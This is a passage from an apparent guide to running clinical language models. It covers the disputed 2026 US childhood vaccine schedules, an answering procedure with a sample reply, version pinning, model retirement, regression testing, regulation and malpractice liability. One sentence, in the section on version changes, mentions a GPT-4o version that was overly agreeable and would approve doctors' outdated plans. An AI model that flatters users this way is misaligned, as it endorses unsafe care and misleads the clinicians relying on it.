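The figure of 18 for 2024 comes from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). CBS News, in *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment calling for fewer childhood vaccines*, reports a drop from 17 to 11, while Medical Economics, in *28 states reject the CDC’s new childhood vaccine schedule, KFF finds* (2026), reports a drop from 13 routine vaccines to seven. The last count is lower because one vaccine can cover several diseases. An answer should name the diseases, since a parent who reads two of these totals may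 think the schedule has changed again.

The academy and the White House both recommend vaccinating all children against measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib (a cause of meningitis), pneumococcal disease, human papillomavirus and chickenpox. They differ on hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus, influenza, meningococcal disease, COVID-19 and RSV, a common lung infection. For these, the White House recommends protection only for high-risk children or leaves the decision to parents and their doctor.

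By late January 2026, 27 states and the District of Columbia had stopped following the new CDC schedule. CIDRAP reports that a majority of states have formally adopted the academy's schedule, but Medical Economics reports that some follow earlier federal recommendations or their own. A model therefore has to look up the particular state's policy. School entry rules are also state law, and the August order advises states to reconsider them.

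In states that have left the federal schedule, it still determines which vaccines most insurers must cover free of charge and what Medicaid and the federal Vaccines for Children programme pay for, as Medical Economics (2026) explained after the March ruling. A parent may therefore need to know what doctors recommend, what the school requires and what the insurer covers.

### The two sides' grounds and the evidence

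The White House gives two main reasons for the shorter list. The first is a federal assessment's finding that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any peer country, and more than twice as many doses as some European nations. The second is that most peer countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education, without mandates. The order also cites parental choice and informed consent.

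The academy and its allies argue that the shorter list would leave children open to preventable illness. They also claim that government agencies skipped required procedures and acted arbitrarily in making it, according to Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*. The government's lawyers reply, in Woodward and Zorn's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), that one judge has "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

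The international comparison is a fair reason to review the schedule. If a country with similar children and good records does well without a routine vaccine, American officials can learn from it. But the assessment's core list contains only vaccines that all the peer countries recommend, so one country's omission removes a vaccine no matter how many others use it. England, for example, gives every baby hepatitis B and rotavirus vaccines. Countries also differ in how common a disease is, how reliably they test pregnant women for hepatitis B and how easily a sick child can see a doctor. The comparison shows what other governments decided, but it doesn't measure what would happen to American children who went without the vaccines.

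The August order came with no new scientific evidence, according to Alvarado (2026) in *Trump signs order seeking to upend childhood vaccine schedule*. The order also recommends splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots. Scientific American's *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule* (2026) says decades of research have shown the combined vaccine to be safe and effective. The separate shots are not on sale in the United States, and Merck, a manufacturer, said bringing them to market could take up to ten years, according to AONL's *President’s Executive Order seeks to overhaul childhood vaccines*. The order keeps the combined vaccine available in the meantime, so waiting for separate shots would leave a child unprotected for years with no known benefit.

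On the medical question, the evidence favours the academy, though more strongly for some vaccines than for others. Independent panels in some wealthy countries don't recommend vaccinating healthy children against COVID-19 or hepatitis A, so the case for individual decisions is better for those vaccines than for measles or polio. How far a state should go in requiring vaccination is a question of values that no trial can settle. But parents who value choice highly may still want to know that the evidence for a vaccine hasn't changed.

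A model shouldn't discount a recommendation because of who signed it, since political direction doesn't by itself make a recommendation wrong. The operator can apply the same three checks to any sudden change, whichever party makes it: whether it came with new evidence, whether a qualified panel reviewed that evidence, and whether the body published its reasons. The January schedule fails at least the second check, and the August order came with no new evidence.

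Ordinary software for keeping a model current would handle this case badly. Ranking by date puts the August order first, although it has the least evidence behind it. If the only statuses are "current" and "superseded", neither fits the January schedule, which a court has blocked but could in principle restore. Its record needs a "suspended" status, a link to the ruling and a date for the next check.

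### A procedure for answering

An operator can build the following steps into the product's instructions.

1. Find out where the patient is being treated, and the details that decide which recommendations apply, such as age, pregnancy and other illnesses. Ask if the user hasn't said.
2. Name the bodies whose advice counts there, with the date of each recommendation. Leave out other countries' bodies unless the user asks about them.
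3. Begin with what the bodies agree on.
4. Explain in a sentence or two why they differ on the rest.
5. Identify the recommendation that applies locally. If the law or an insurer requires something different, report that separately.
6. Recommend a course of action, or explain that the choice depends on the patient's values and what might tip it.

A choice should depend on personal values when people who accept the same facts could reasonably choose differently and will mostly bear the consequences themselves. Whether to have a mammogram every year or every two years is such a choice. Vaccination fits less well, because parents choose on a child's behalf and an unvaccinated child can infect others.

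As with contested trials, a committee of clinicians should settle steps 2 to 5 in advance for disputes that come up often. GPT-5 performed poorly on the Chinese guidelines, which suggests that a model may miss the conflict without this preparation.

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a mother asks which vaccines her eight-week-old son needs at his check-up, and whether the government has dropped some of them. Her state's health department follows the academy's schedule. Her son is healthy and had his first hepatitis B dose at birth. She had the RSV vaccine late in pregnancy, so he doesn't normally need the RSV antibody. A good answer could read:

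> Your son is due vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib and pneumococcal disease, which the American Academy of Pediatrics and the White House both recommend for all babies. They differ on two others that are due now, hepatitis B and rotavirus. The academy's January 2026 schedule, which your state follows, recommends both for every baby. A presidential order from August leaves them to parents and doctors, except for babies at high risk of hepatitis B. The order is based mainly on other countries' recommendations and on parental choice, and it came with no new evidence against either vaccine. A federal court has blocked a similar change to the national schedule. I recommend that he has both at this visit. He must have his first rotavirus dose before he is 15 weeks old, so he could miss it if you wait. In rare cases this vaccine causes a bowel blockage, and the doctor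 can tell you what signs to look for. The doctor should know beforehand if he has ever had a bowel blockage or if an immune disorder runs in the family. The order also suggests a separate visit for each vaccine where possible, but the academy warns that delaying vaccines is risky because it leaves him unprotected for longer. Most insurance should cover all of these, and the clinic can confirm that. The decision is yours, and his doctor can talk through any worries.

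In a state that follows the White House list, the second paragraph would need to include that fact, and the school requirements might differ. The medical recommendation would stay the same, because rotavirus affects babies the same way in every state. Breast screening in England is different because the local programme reflects a considered judgement about costs and benefits for that population.

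### Whether patients still get advice

One objection is that this much detail leaves people without advice. The mother asked what her son needs, and an answer that lists the positions of the academy, the White House, the court and the state may only convince her that nobody knows. People who are ill or frightened are the least able to weigh four organisations' positions against one another.

The objection is valid for answers that stop at the list. The procedure avoids this by starting with the agreed vaccines, including only differences that could change what the mother does, and ending with a recommendation. In an emergency, the model should give the local recommendation first and leave any explanation until later. For example, a doctor who asks about an SGLT2 inhibitor for a patient with ketones in the blood needs to be told to stop the drug, without the history of three specialties.

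The model should briefly explain the dispute along with the academy's recommendation, even though giving the recommendation alone would be simpler. This mother has already heard that the government dropped some vaccines, and if the answer ignores that, she may reasonably wonder what else was left out. Explaining the disagreement also lets her check the reasoning.

A model that recommends rotavirus vaccine takes a position, as a paediatrician would, and others will object that any recommendation is political. The operator guards against bias by applying the same questions about evidence, review and published reasons to every recognised body. If the appeals court lets Kennedy's appointees return and they vote for the shorter list, the federal recommendation will change and the model must report the change. Whether its medical advice should change too depends on the evidence the panel publishes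 with the vote.

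## Pinning versions and releasing updates

A panel's vote or a court ruling can change the right answer overnight, and the operator of a clinical language model then has to update a product that doctors are already using. The operator can test the update properly only if the rest of the product stays the same. Version pinning keeps it the same by fixing the exact model, instructions and document collection, which the operator then changes only in a deliberate release.

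### What has to stay fixed

Suppliers offer most models as snapshots, which are copies of the weights that don't change after release. Pinning a snapshot isn't enough to keep a product's answers stable, because other parts of the product also affect them.

| Part | What to fix or record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's name for one snapshot | The name starts to refer to a newer snapshot |
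| Standing instructions | The full text, in the operator's own files | A colleague edits a sentence |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, length limit, randomness | The supplier alters a default |
| Documents | A dated copy, with each guideline's edition and validity dates | A nightly download adds or removes some |
| Search | Splitting rules, embedding model, ranking formula, number of passages | A software update alters a default |

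Even a simple search has many settings. For their NICE system, Lewis and colleagues split long sections into pieces that overlapped by 50 tokens, tuned the constants in the keyword formula and compared several embedding models. If they switched embedding models later, they would have to re-embed all 10,195 passages, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

Adding a guideline on one subject can also change the search results for another. In the keyword formula, the weight of a word is

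IDF = ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1],

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose 20 of the 10,195 passages contain "ketones", and a new guideline adds 60 more that all contain it. The word's weight falls from 6.2 to 4.8, which may reorder the results for questions that have nothing to do with the new guideline. Every change to the collection therefore needs its own version number, even if nobody has touched the model.

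A pinned model can still word its answer to the same question differently each time, because it chooses each token partly at random. Operators used to reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but some newer models no longer accept it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the October 2026 version of its developer interface. A tester should therefore ask important questions several times and compare how often each version gets them wrong.

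### How a model can change under the same name

Some model names are aliases, which the supplier moves from one snapshot to the next. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and moved it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, according to its *Changelog*. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind its "latest" alias.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, undated names of older Claude models are aliases, but since the 4.6 generation an undated name refers to one fixed snapshot.

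Even a fixed snapshot can start to behave differently. Anthropic keeps the weights constant but sometimes updates the software around them, including the safety filters and the code that picks each token. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, without changing the models' names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. A hospital that sends either model photographs of rashes would have needed to rerun its tests.

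Changes that a supplier doesn't announce are harder to prove. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o graded the work of other AI agents. The same dated snapshot was used in May and June 2026, but a measure of its influence on the agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. This is weak evidence, because a fault in their own software could also have produced eight zeros.

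An operator can guard against both kinds of change by asking the live product a few dozen fixed questions every day. If the answers shift when nobody has made a release, staff should investigate before they trust the earlier test results.

### What changes between versions

In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 191 multiple-choice questions from the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. The menu showed "GPT-4" both times, and the researchers couldn't find out which snapshot they were using. The score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% (P = 0.027). With a net gain of 11 questions, that P value implies that about 16 answers became right and 5 became wrong.

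Other comparisons are less favourable. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reports that correct diagnoses fell from 29 to 19 out of about 75 cases between two GPT-4 snapshots tested in the summer of 2023. With so few cases and apparently one run of each version, chance could explain the drop. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answer in seven of 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to guidelines and others took it further away.

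Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

P(new answer wrong | old answer right).

They looked for warning signs, such as low confidence on the new model's part, that would identify these answers without a marked test. No sign worked best for every task and every update. They studied small models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, so results in medicine could differ. For now, an operator has no good substitute for asking the questions again.

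An update can also harm the search. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), researchers asked models whether search results were relevant to a query. With one of two prompts, GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of the judgements wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right. If a clinical product uses a model to filter its search results, similar errors could remove the current guideline before it reaches the main model.

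An update can also make a model's advice worse without changing its medical knowledge. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* mentions a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was overly agreeable. Such a model would approve more of the outdated plans that doctors proposed, even if it could still recite the current guideline.

### Retirement dates

Pinning only works while the supplier keeps the snapshot running. The table gives the notice periods in force in December 2026.

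| Supplier | Minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 (August 2025) closes on 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) closed on 30 November 2026 |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 3 Pro Preview has closed |

These two dated snapshots lasted 16 and 14 months. OpenAI may give less notice than the general rule suggests for safety or compliance reasons, and it announced the January 2027 closure of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a hospital has to check the schedule of the company that runs its model.

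After Anthropic retires a Claude model, requests to it fail, and a product with no replacement ready stops returning answers. Fine-tuned models shut down with their base model. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will also stop letting existing customers start new self-service fine-tuning jobs. After that, a hospital that used this service to train a model on revised advice won't be able to repeat the training on a replacement model through OpenAI.

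Vendors also retire the models used as automatic graders. A hospital that grades answers with GPT-5, as Zeng and colleagues did, will need to validate another grader when that model is retired, before comparing new scores with old ones.

A hospital can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so the developer can't withdraw it. The hospital then has to run and secure the model itself, and decide when it is too old to use.

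### A stable model and a faster guidance collection

A product with a pinned model is easy to audit because last month's test results still apply, but the model's knowledge goes out of date. Ahmed and colleagues found that 12 models answered questions about long-settled medical reversals almost perfectly, but most did significantly worse on recent ones. GPT-4o answered 76% of the recent questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87%, though those questions may have been harder.

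An unpinned product may gain newer knowledge and better reasoning without any work by the hospital, but each change reaches patients untested. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models scored higher on average, but models from the same period varied so much that release date was a poor guide to performance. It recommends freezing versions and testing again before upgrading.

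The usual compromise is to pin the model and keep the guidance in a separate collection with its own version numbers. The model might change twice a year and the guidance every week. Each answer then lists both versions, such as model release 7 and guidance release 112, and staff can replace a withdrawn recommendation without changing the model.

The compromise leaves the old advice in the model's weights, so the model can still repeat it when the search misses the new advice or the model applies only part of it.

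Opinions differ somewhat on how much to test when only the guidance changes. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for AI dietary advice, allows partial retesting only if a change is isolated and can't alter clinical decisions. Revised recommendations are meant to alter those decisions, so this rule could require a lot of retesting every week. A reasonable compromise is to test the affected topic thoroughly, run a smaller set of questions on everything else, and run the full test once a quarter.

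### A release from start to finish

If the American heart-attack panel dropped its recommendation of routine beta-blockers for patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above, its announcement would trigger a release. Other triggers include a drug-safety alert, a supplier's notice that it is retiring the model, a doctor's report of a bad answer and a failed daily check. A named person has to receive all of these, with a deputy to cover holidays.

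That person then looks for everything that depends on the old recommendation. The search should cover the recommendation's record, the hospital's heart-attack protocol, discharge templates, the product's instructions and the test questions whose answers are now wrong. It should also cover the committee's earlier note on the disputed trials, which the revision has made obsolete. Some of these will not be linked to the recommendation's record, so staff should also search for "beta-blocker" and for drug names such as metoprolol and bisoprolol.

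Testing covers the revised recommendation and closely related advice. The product should no longer recommend routinely starting the drug in the patients concerned, but it should still recommend the drug when the ejection fraction is below 40%, and it shouldn't tell patients who already take the drug to stop. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, calls for a permanent set of test questions and a fresh set at each update. Without the fresh set, staff may keep adjusting the product until it passes the same questions while improving little else.

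A cardiologist and a pharmacist approve the release. They need to see the answers that changed as well as the scores. At least one of them should have had no part in writing the revision.

The operator can first run a new model on copies of real questions without showing anyone its answers, then have one ward use it for two weeks. If the ward asks 50 questions a day and clinicians who check all 700 answers find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3/700, or about 0.4%. A guidance revision should have a shorter one-ward trial, because wards will be following different advice until the trial ends.

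The operator also needs to be able to roll back a faulty update. It should be able to roll back the model and the guidance separately, because restoring last month's entire product would also restore any recommendation withdrawn since then. The operator also can't return to a model once the provider has retired it. A hospital that moved off GPT-5 on 10 December 2026 could go back to it for only one day, so it should move months before the retirement date.

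Users then get a short notice of what changed, for whom and from what date. A notice reading only "Guidance updated" is too vague to be useful. For a serious change, the hospital can use its records to find doctors who recently received the old answer and contact them directly.

Finally, the log has to contain enough detail to reconstruct any answer later, for instance if a patient sues. It should hold the time, both release numbers, the whole conversation, the passages the search returned, the answer and any edits by staff. Like any medical record, it needs protection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends saving transcripts where possible, since the original model may no longer be available to query.

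### When a better average hides a dangerous answer

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests an upgrade on a fixed set of 300 questions. The old version answers 252 correctly (84%) and the new one 270 (90%). The new version corrects 24 of the old version's wrong answers but gets 6 questions wrong that the old version got right.

McNemar's test checks whether such a gain could be luck. It ignores the 270 questions on which the two versions are both right or both wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 30 would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, is

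P = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0014,

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 30. The improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

One of the six broken answers is about a woman who is 20 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure. The old version's answer was labetalol, a standard choice. The new version's answer is lisinopril, which doctors avoid in pregnancy because it can injure or kill the fetus.

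McNemar's test gives this error the same weight as a wrong follow-up interval. If the hospital counts it as 50 minor errors and treats all the other changes as minor, the upgrade gains 24 points and loses 5 + 50, for a net loss of 31. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, but any weight above 19 gives a net loss.

Simple measures of change can miss the problem. *RADE* defines behavioural drift as the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a referral to a human. Both versions answered all 300 questions, so the drift here is zero. The framework therefore also checks whether the answers are correct.

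In radiology, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured high-risk errors separately from accuracy. Giving models clean evidence written by clinicians cut these errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Larger models and extra computing time had less effect, and the researchers concluded that higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a deployment is safer.

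The lisinopril answer doesn't prove that the old version is safer. Some of the 24 corrected answers may have been just as dangerous, and keeping the old version would leave those errors in use. The clinicians should list every serious error made by either version. They should also ask both versions the pregnancy question many times, because a single run can miss an occasional error. If a version gives the bad answer 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 64% chance of revealing it and 60 runs have a 95% chance.

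If the error is real, the hospital should hold the upgrade and look for the cause. The search may no longer return the passage on pregnancy, or the new model may overlook it. After a repair, staff rerun the full set of questions and add others about drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, since the repair may have fixed only the known question. If the old version is more dangerous overall, the hospital could release the new one but block drug questions about pregnant patients.

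### Routine revisions and urgent withdrawals

The full procedure is too slow when a regulator withdraws a drug or a trial finds that a common practice is killing patients, so these cases need a shorter one. These time targets are suggestions for a hospital to adapt, and no regulator sets them.

| Step | Routine revision | Urgent safety withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which route applies | 2 working days | 1 hour |
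| Stop the old advice or put a warning above it | With the release | 4 hours |
| Give all users tested, approved new advice | 30 days | 24 hours |
| Run the full test set | Before release | Within 7 days |

If the product answers 40 questions a day on the topic, a 30-day delay means up to 1,200 answers based on the old advice. That may be acceptable if the new evidence slightly changes a follow-up interval, but not if it shows that a recommended practice raises mortality.

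Staff should replace the old document with a short statement that the practice has been withdrawn, and display that statement above any answer on the topic. One senior clinician and one technician can approve the change. Because it skips the staged release, someone should read every answer on the topic for the first few days.

### What regulators require

US law excludes some decision-support software from its definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must, among other conditions, advise health professionals rather than patients, not analyse medical images or signals, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software just because it gives a professional a single recommendation,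 provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

If a product is a medical device, its manufacturer may need FDA clearance for a significant change. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Regular updates to clinical guidance, with fixed tests and pass marks, seem well suited to such a plan. A switch to a model that doesn't exist yet would be much harder to describe in advance.

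Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess such software, and the manufacturer must tell that body about planned substantial changes. A software revision that changes the device's performance, safety or interpretation of data also needs a new device identifier.

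The EU's AI Act adds duties, including risk management, automatic logging and human oversight, for medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned for in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Anyone else who substantially modifies such a device takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital should get legal advice before replacing the model inside a certified product.

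The Act's original text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028, so suppliers should check the current legal text before planning around either date. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models.

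### Naming the version in published studies

Hospitals also rely on published tests, which are of little use if readers can't tell which model the researchers tested. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review that pooled mental health results from several snapshots under the label "GPT-4". The pooled figure may therefore not describe any system a clinician could use.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for medical research, and Zhang notes that it requires the model's name, version and snapshot date. The CHART statement, published as *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), covers studies of chatbots that give health advice and also calls for version identifiers.

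Many researchers do not yet follow this advice. All 246 radiology studies reviewed in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version and 35.8% gave the date of access. If a study reports a good result but neither detail, a hospital should treat the result as a reason to test the model it can buy.

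## Who is liable when advice follows a superseded standard

If outdated advice injures a patient, she can sue the clinician, the hospital, the company that sells the product, or several of them. Claims against clinicians usually allege negligence. A claim against a company may instead allege that its product was defective, which can spare the patient from proving that anyone was careless.

### What a patient has to prove

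Suppose that in December 2026 a doctor asks a clinical language model what blood sugar to aim for in an adult on a ventilator. The model answers 80 to 110 mg/dl, the doctor orders it, and the patient's blood sugar falls so low that she suffers brain damage. To win a negligence claim, she has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach harmed her. The duty is rarely in dispute, because doctors owe one to their patients.

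A clinician breaches the duty of care by falling below the standard of care, which *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026) defines as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. A bad outcome doesn't prove a breach, since competent treatment sometimes fails.

Causation is often harder to prove, even for a practice that a trial has shown to be harmful. The patient has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. If a treatment multiplies the risk of an outcome by R and protects nobody from it, the share of treated patients' cases that it caused is

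1 − 1/R,

which is above one half only if R is above 2. By this formula, NICE-SUGAR's death rates of 27.5% and 24.9% mean that tight control caused about 9% of the deaths among patients who received it, so a family with no other evidence would fail to show that it probably killed their relative. For severe hypoglycaemia, with rates of 6.8% and 0.5%, the share is about 93%. The patient with brain damage therefore has a much stronger claim than most bereaved families would.

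Some American states let patients recover damages for losing a chance of survival, even when that chance was below 50%. The House of Lords, then the highest court for English cases, refused to allow this in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

### How courts decide what competent care was

American courts traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily did. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which lets a jury find that a whole specialty has been careless. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors liable for not testing a woman under 40 for glaucoma, although their specialty didn't routinely test people of that age.

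In 2024 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, approved a restatement on medical malpractice. It defines the standard of care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent, and it allows a jury to find that a common practice falls short of that standard. The restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

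The choice between custom and competence matters most after a medical reversal. American intensive care units didn't abandon tight glucose control after NICE-SUGAR, so under a pure custom test, a doctor using the old target in 2010 could have pointed to colleagues doing the same. Under the restatement, a jury could decide that those colleagues were wrong too.

Guidelines are evidence of competent care but don't define it. In an American trial, an expert witness usually introduces the guideline, and the other side's expert can argue that it was weak, outdated or not meant for the patient. In England, the High Court case *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019) concerned a surgeon who departed from a NICE guideline on arthritic knees. The judge held that such a departure is likely to call for an explanation but doesn't by itself establish negligence.

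Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject expert support that lacks one. Many American states have a similar rule. Pennsylvania's version, from *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), requires support from a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals.

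Advising a patient is a separate duty. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors have had to take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. American states are divided between a similar rule and one based on what doctors customarily disclose.

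Courts judge care by what doctors could have known when they gave it. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after receiving spinal anaesthetic that had been contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Nobody knew of that danger at the time, and Lord Denning warned, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Similarly, a doctor who followed the 2004 position statement while it was current isn't negligent because of the 2009 trial.

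Courts also allow doctors some time to catch up with new evidence. In *Crawford v Board of Governors of Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), the Court of Appeal excused an anaesthetist who had missed a warning published in *The Lancet* about six months before the operation. But the judge in *Bolam* told the jury that a doctor can't stubbornly keep to an old technique once substantially all informed opinion is against it. A doctor who used tight glucose control in April 2009, a month after NICE-SUGAR was published, would have had a good defence, but a doctor who used it today would have almost none.

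### Old and new advice, followed or refused

The usual analysis of liability for AI advice is Price, Gerke and Cohen's *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They compared cases by whether the system recommends standard care, whether the recommendation is right, and whether the doctor follows it. A doctor who gives standard care is generally safe from liability, while one who gives nonstandard care on the system's advice may be liable if the patient is injured. They warned, as MedTech Dive reported, that this could lead doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned.

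Their scheme does not account for changes in the standard of care over time. Superseded advice sounds familiar because it was once standard care, while advice that follows a new trial can sound wrong until the guideline changes. The table adapts their analysis to advice that is behind or ahead of the current guideline and assumes that the patient is harmed in every case.

| Model's advice | Clinician's decision | Clinician's likely position |
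|---|---|---|
| Superseded | Follows it | Exposed, unless respectable experts still support the old practice |
| Superseded | Overrides it and gives current care | Usually protected |
| Ahead of the guideline | Follows it | Defensible with good evidence and the patient's informed agreement |
| Ahead of the guideline | Refuses it and follows the guideline | Usually protected, but less so as evidence builds up |

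**The clinician follows superseded advice.** The doctor who ordered the old target of 80 to 110 in 2026 is in a weak position. The current target was easy to look up, and trusting the product is unlikely to excuse him, because competent doctors check advice that could seriously injure someone. His best argument is that the hospital supplied the product, told staff to use it and assured them that its guidance was current. This argument may move part of the cost to the hospital or the supplier, but it probably won't defeat the patient's claim.

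**The clinician overrides superseded advice.** Suppose instead that the doctor rejects the answer, aims for 140 to 180, and the patient dies of an infection. Her family's lawyer finds the log and argues that he ignored a warning from an advanced system. The doctor can cite the current guideline in his defense. A note such as "product gave pre-2009 target; used current range" would rebut much of the lawyer's argument and would also alert the hospital to the fault.

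**The clinician follows advice that is ahead of the guideline.** Suppose the doctor treating the heart-attack patient with a normal ejection fraction does not prescribe a beta-blocker because of the newer trials that the model described. The patient then has a second heart attack.

In England, the doctor could probably satisfy the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests by citing the pooled trials and the specialists who want routine use to end. In the United States, he would need experts willing to testify that competent cardiologists were already doing the same. His position is much better if he told the patient about the guideline and recorded her choice. She would also struggle to prove causation, because even at the end of the pooled confidence interval that most favours the drug, it would have prevented only 13% of such events.

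That defence depends on the quality of the evidence. A doctor who adopted the Leuven target in late 2001, after one trial in one hospital, would have had less expert support than one who adopted it after the 2004 position statement.

**The clinician rejects advice that is ahead of the guideline.** If the doctor prescribes metoprolol as the guideline recommends and the woman faints from a slow heartbeat and breaks her hip, he probably isn't liable. But unlike the anaesthetist in *Crawford*, who hadn't seen the article, he can't easily claim that he didn't know about the trials, because the model showed them to him. He should at least be able to explain why he preferred the guideline, and under *Montgomery* he may have to tell the woman that leaving the drug out is a reasonable alternative.

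In a fifth situation, the model gives current, standard advice and a doctor rejects it out of habit. This is riskier for the doctor than refusing advice that is still new, because there is a log of him receiving the right answer and choosing the old one.

### What mock jurors thought

American juries often decide malpractice cases, and their likely verdicts also influence settlements. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 to test how potential jurors react. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an approved, routinely used AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether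 a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults in 2023 and added German adults and doctors. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than laypeople's. Higher scores mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

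| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but its confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

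Every group rated a doctor lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Accepting nonstandard advice scored slightly higher than rejecting it in 2020, but the later samples showed no clear difference. Tobia and colleagues therefore concluded that malpractice law is unlikely to stop doctors from using AI and may encourage it. If they are right, liability could also help entrench whatever a model recommends.

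The experiments are weaker evidence about superseded advice. Participants knew that the 4,500 mg dose was nonstandard but had no reason to think that a panel had tried it and withdrawn it as dangerous. In a real trial, an expert witness would tell jurors about the withdrawal, and they would probably be harsher on a doctor who followed the advice. Participants also read only one short story each, heard no rival experts and didn't deliberate. The 2020 analysis excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks, though including them didn't change the result.

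The difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the samples also differ in other ways. A doctor shouldn't rely on a difference of a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale when deciding whether to follow a questionable answer.

### Hospitals, developers and publishers

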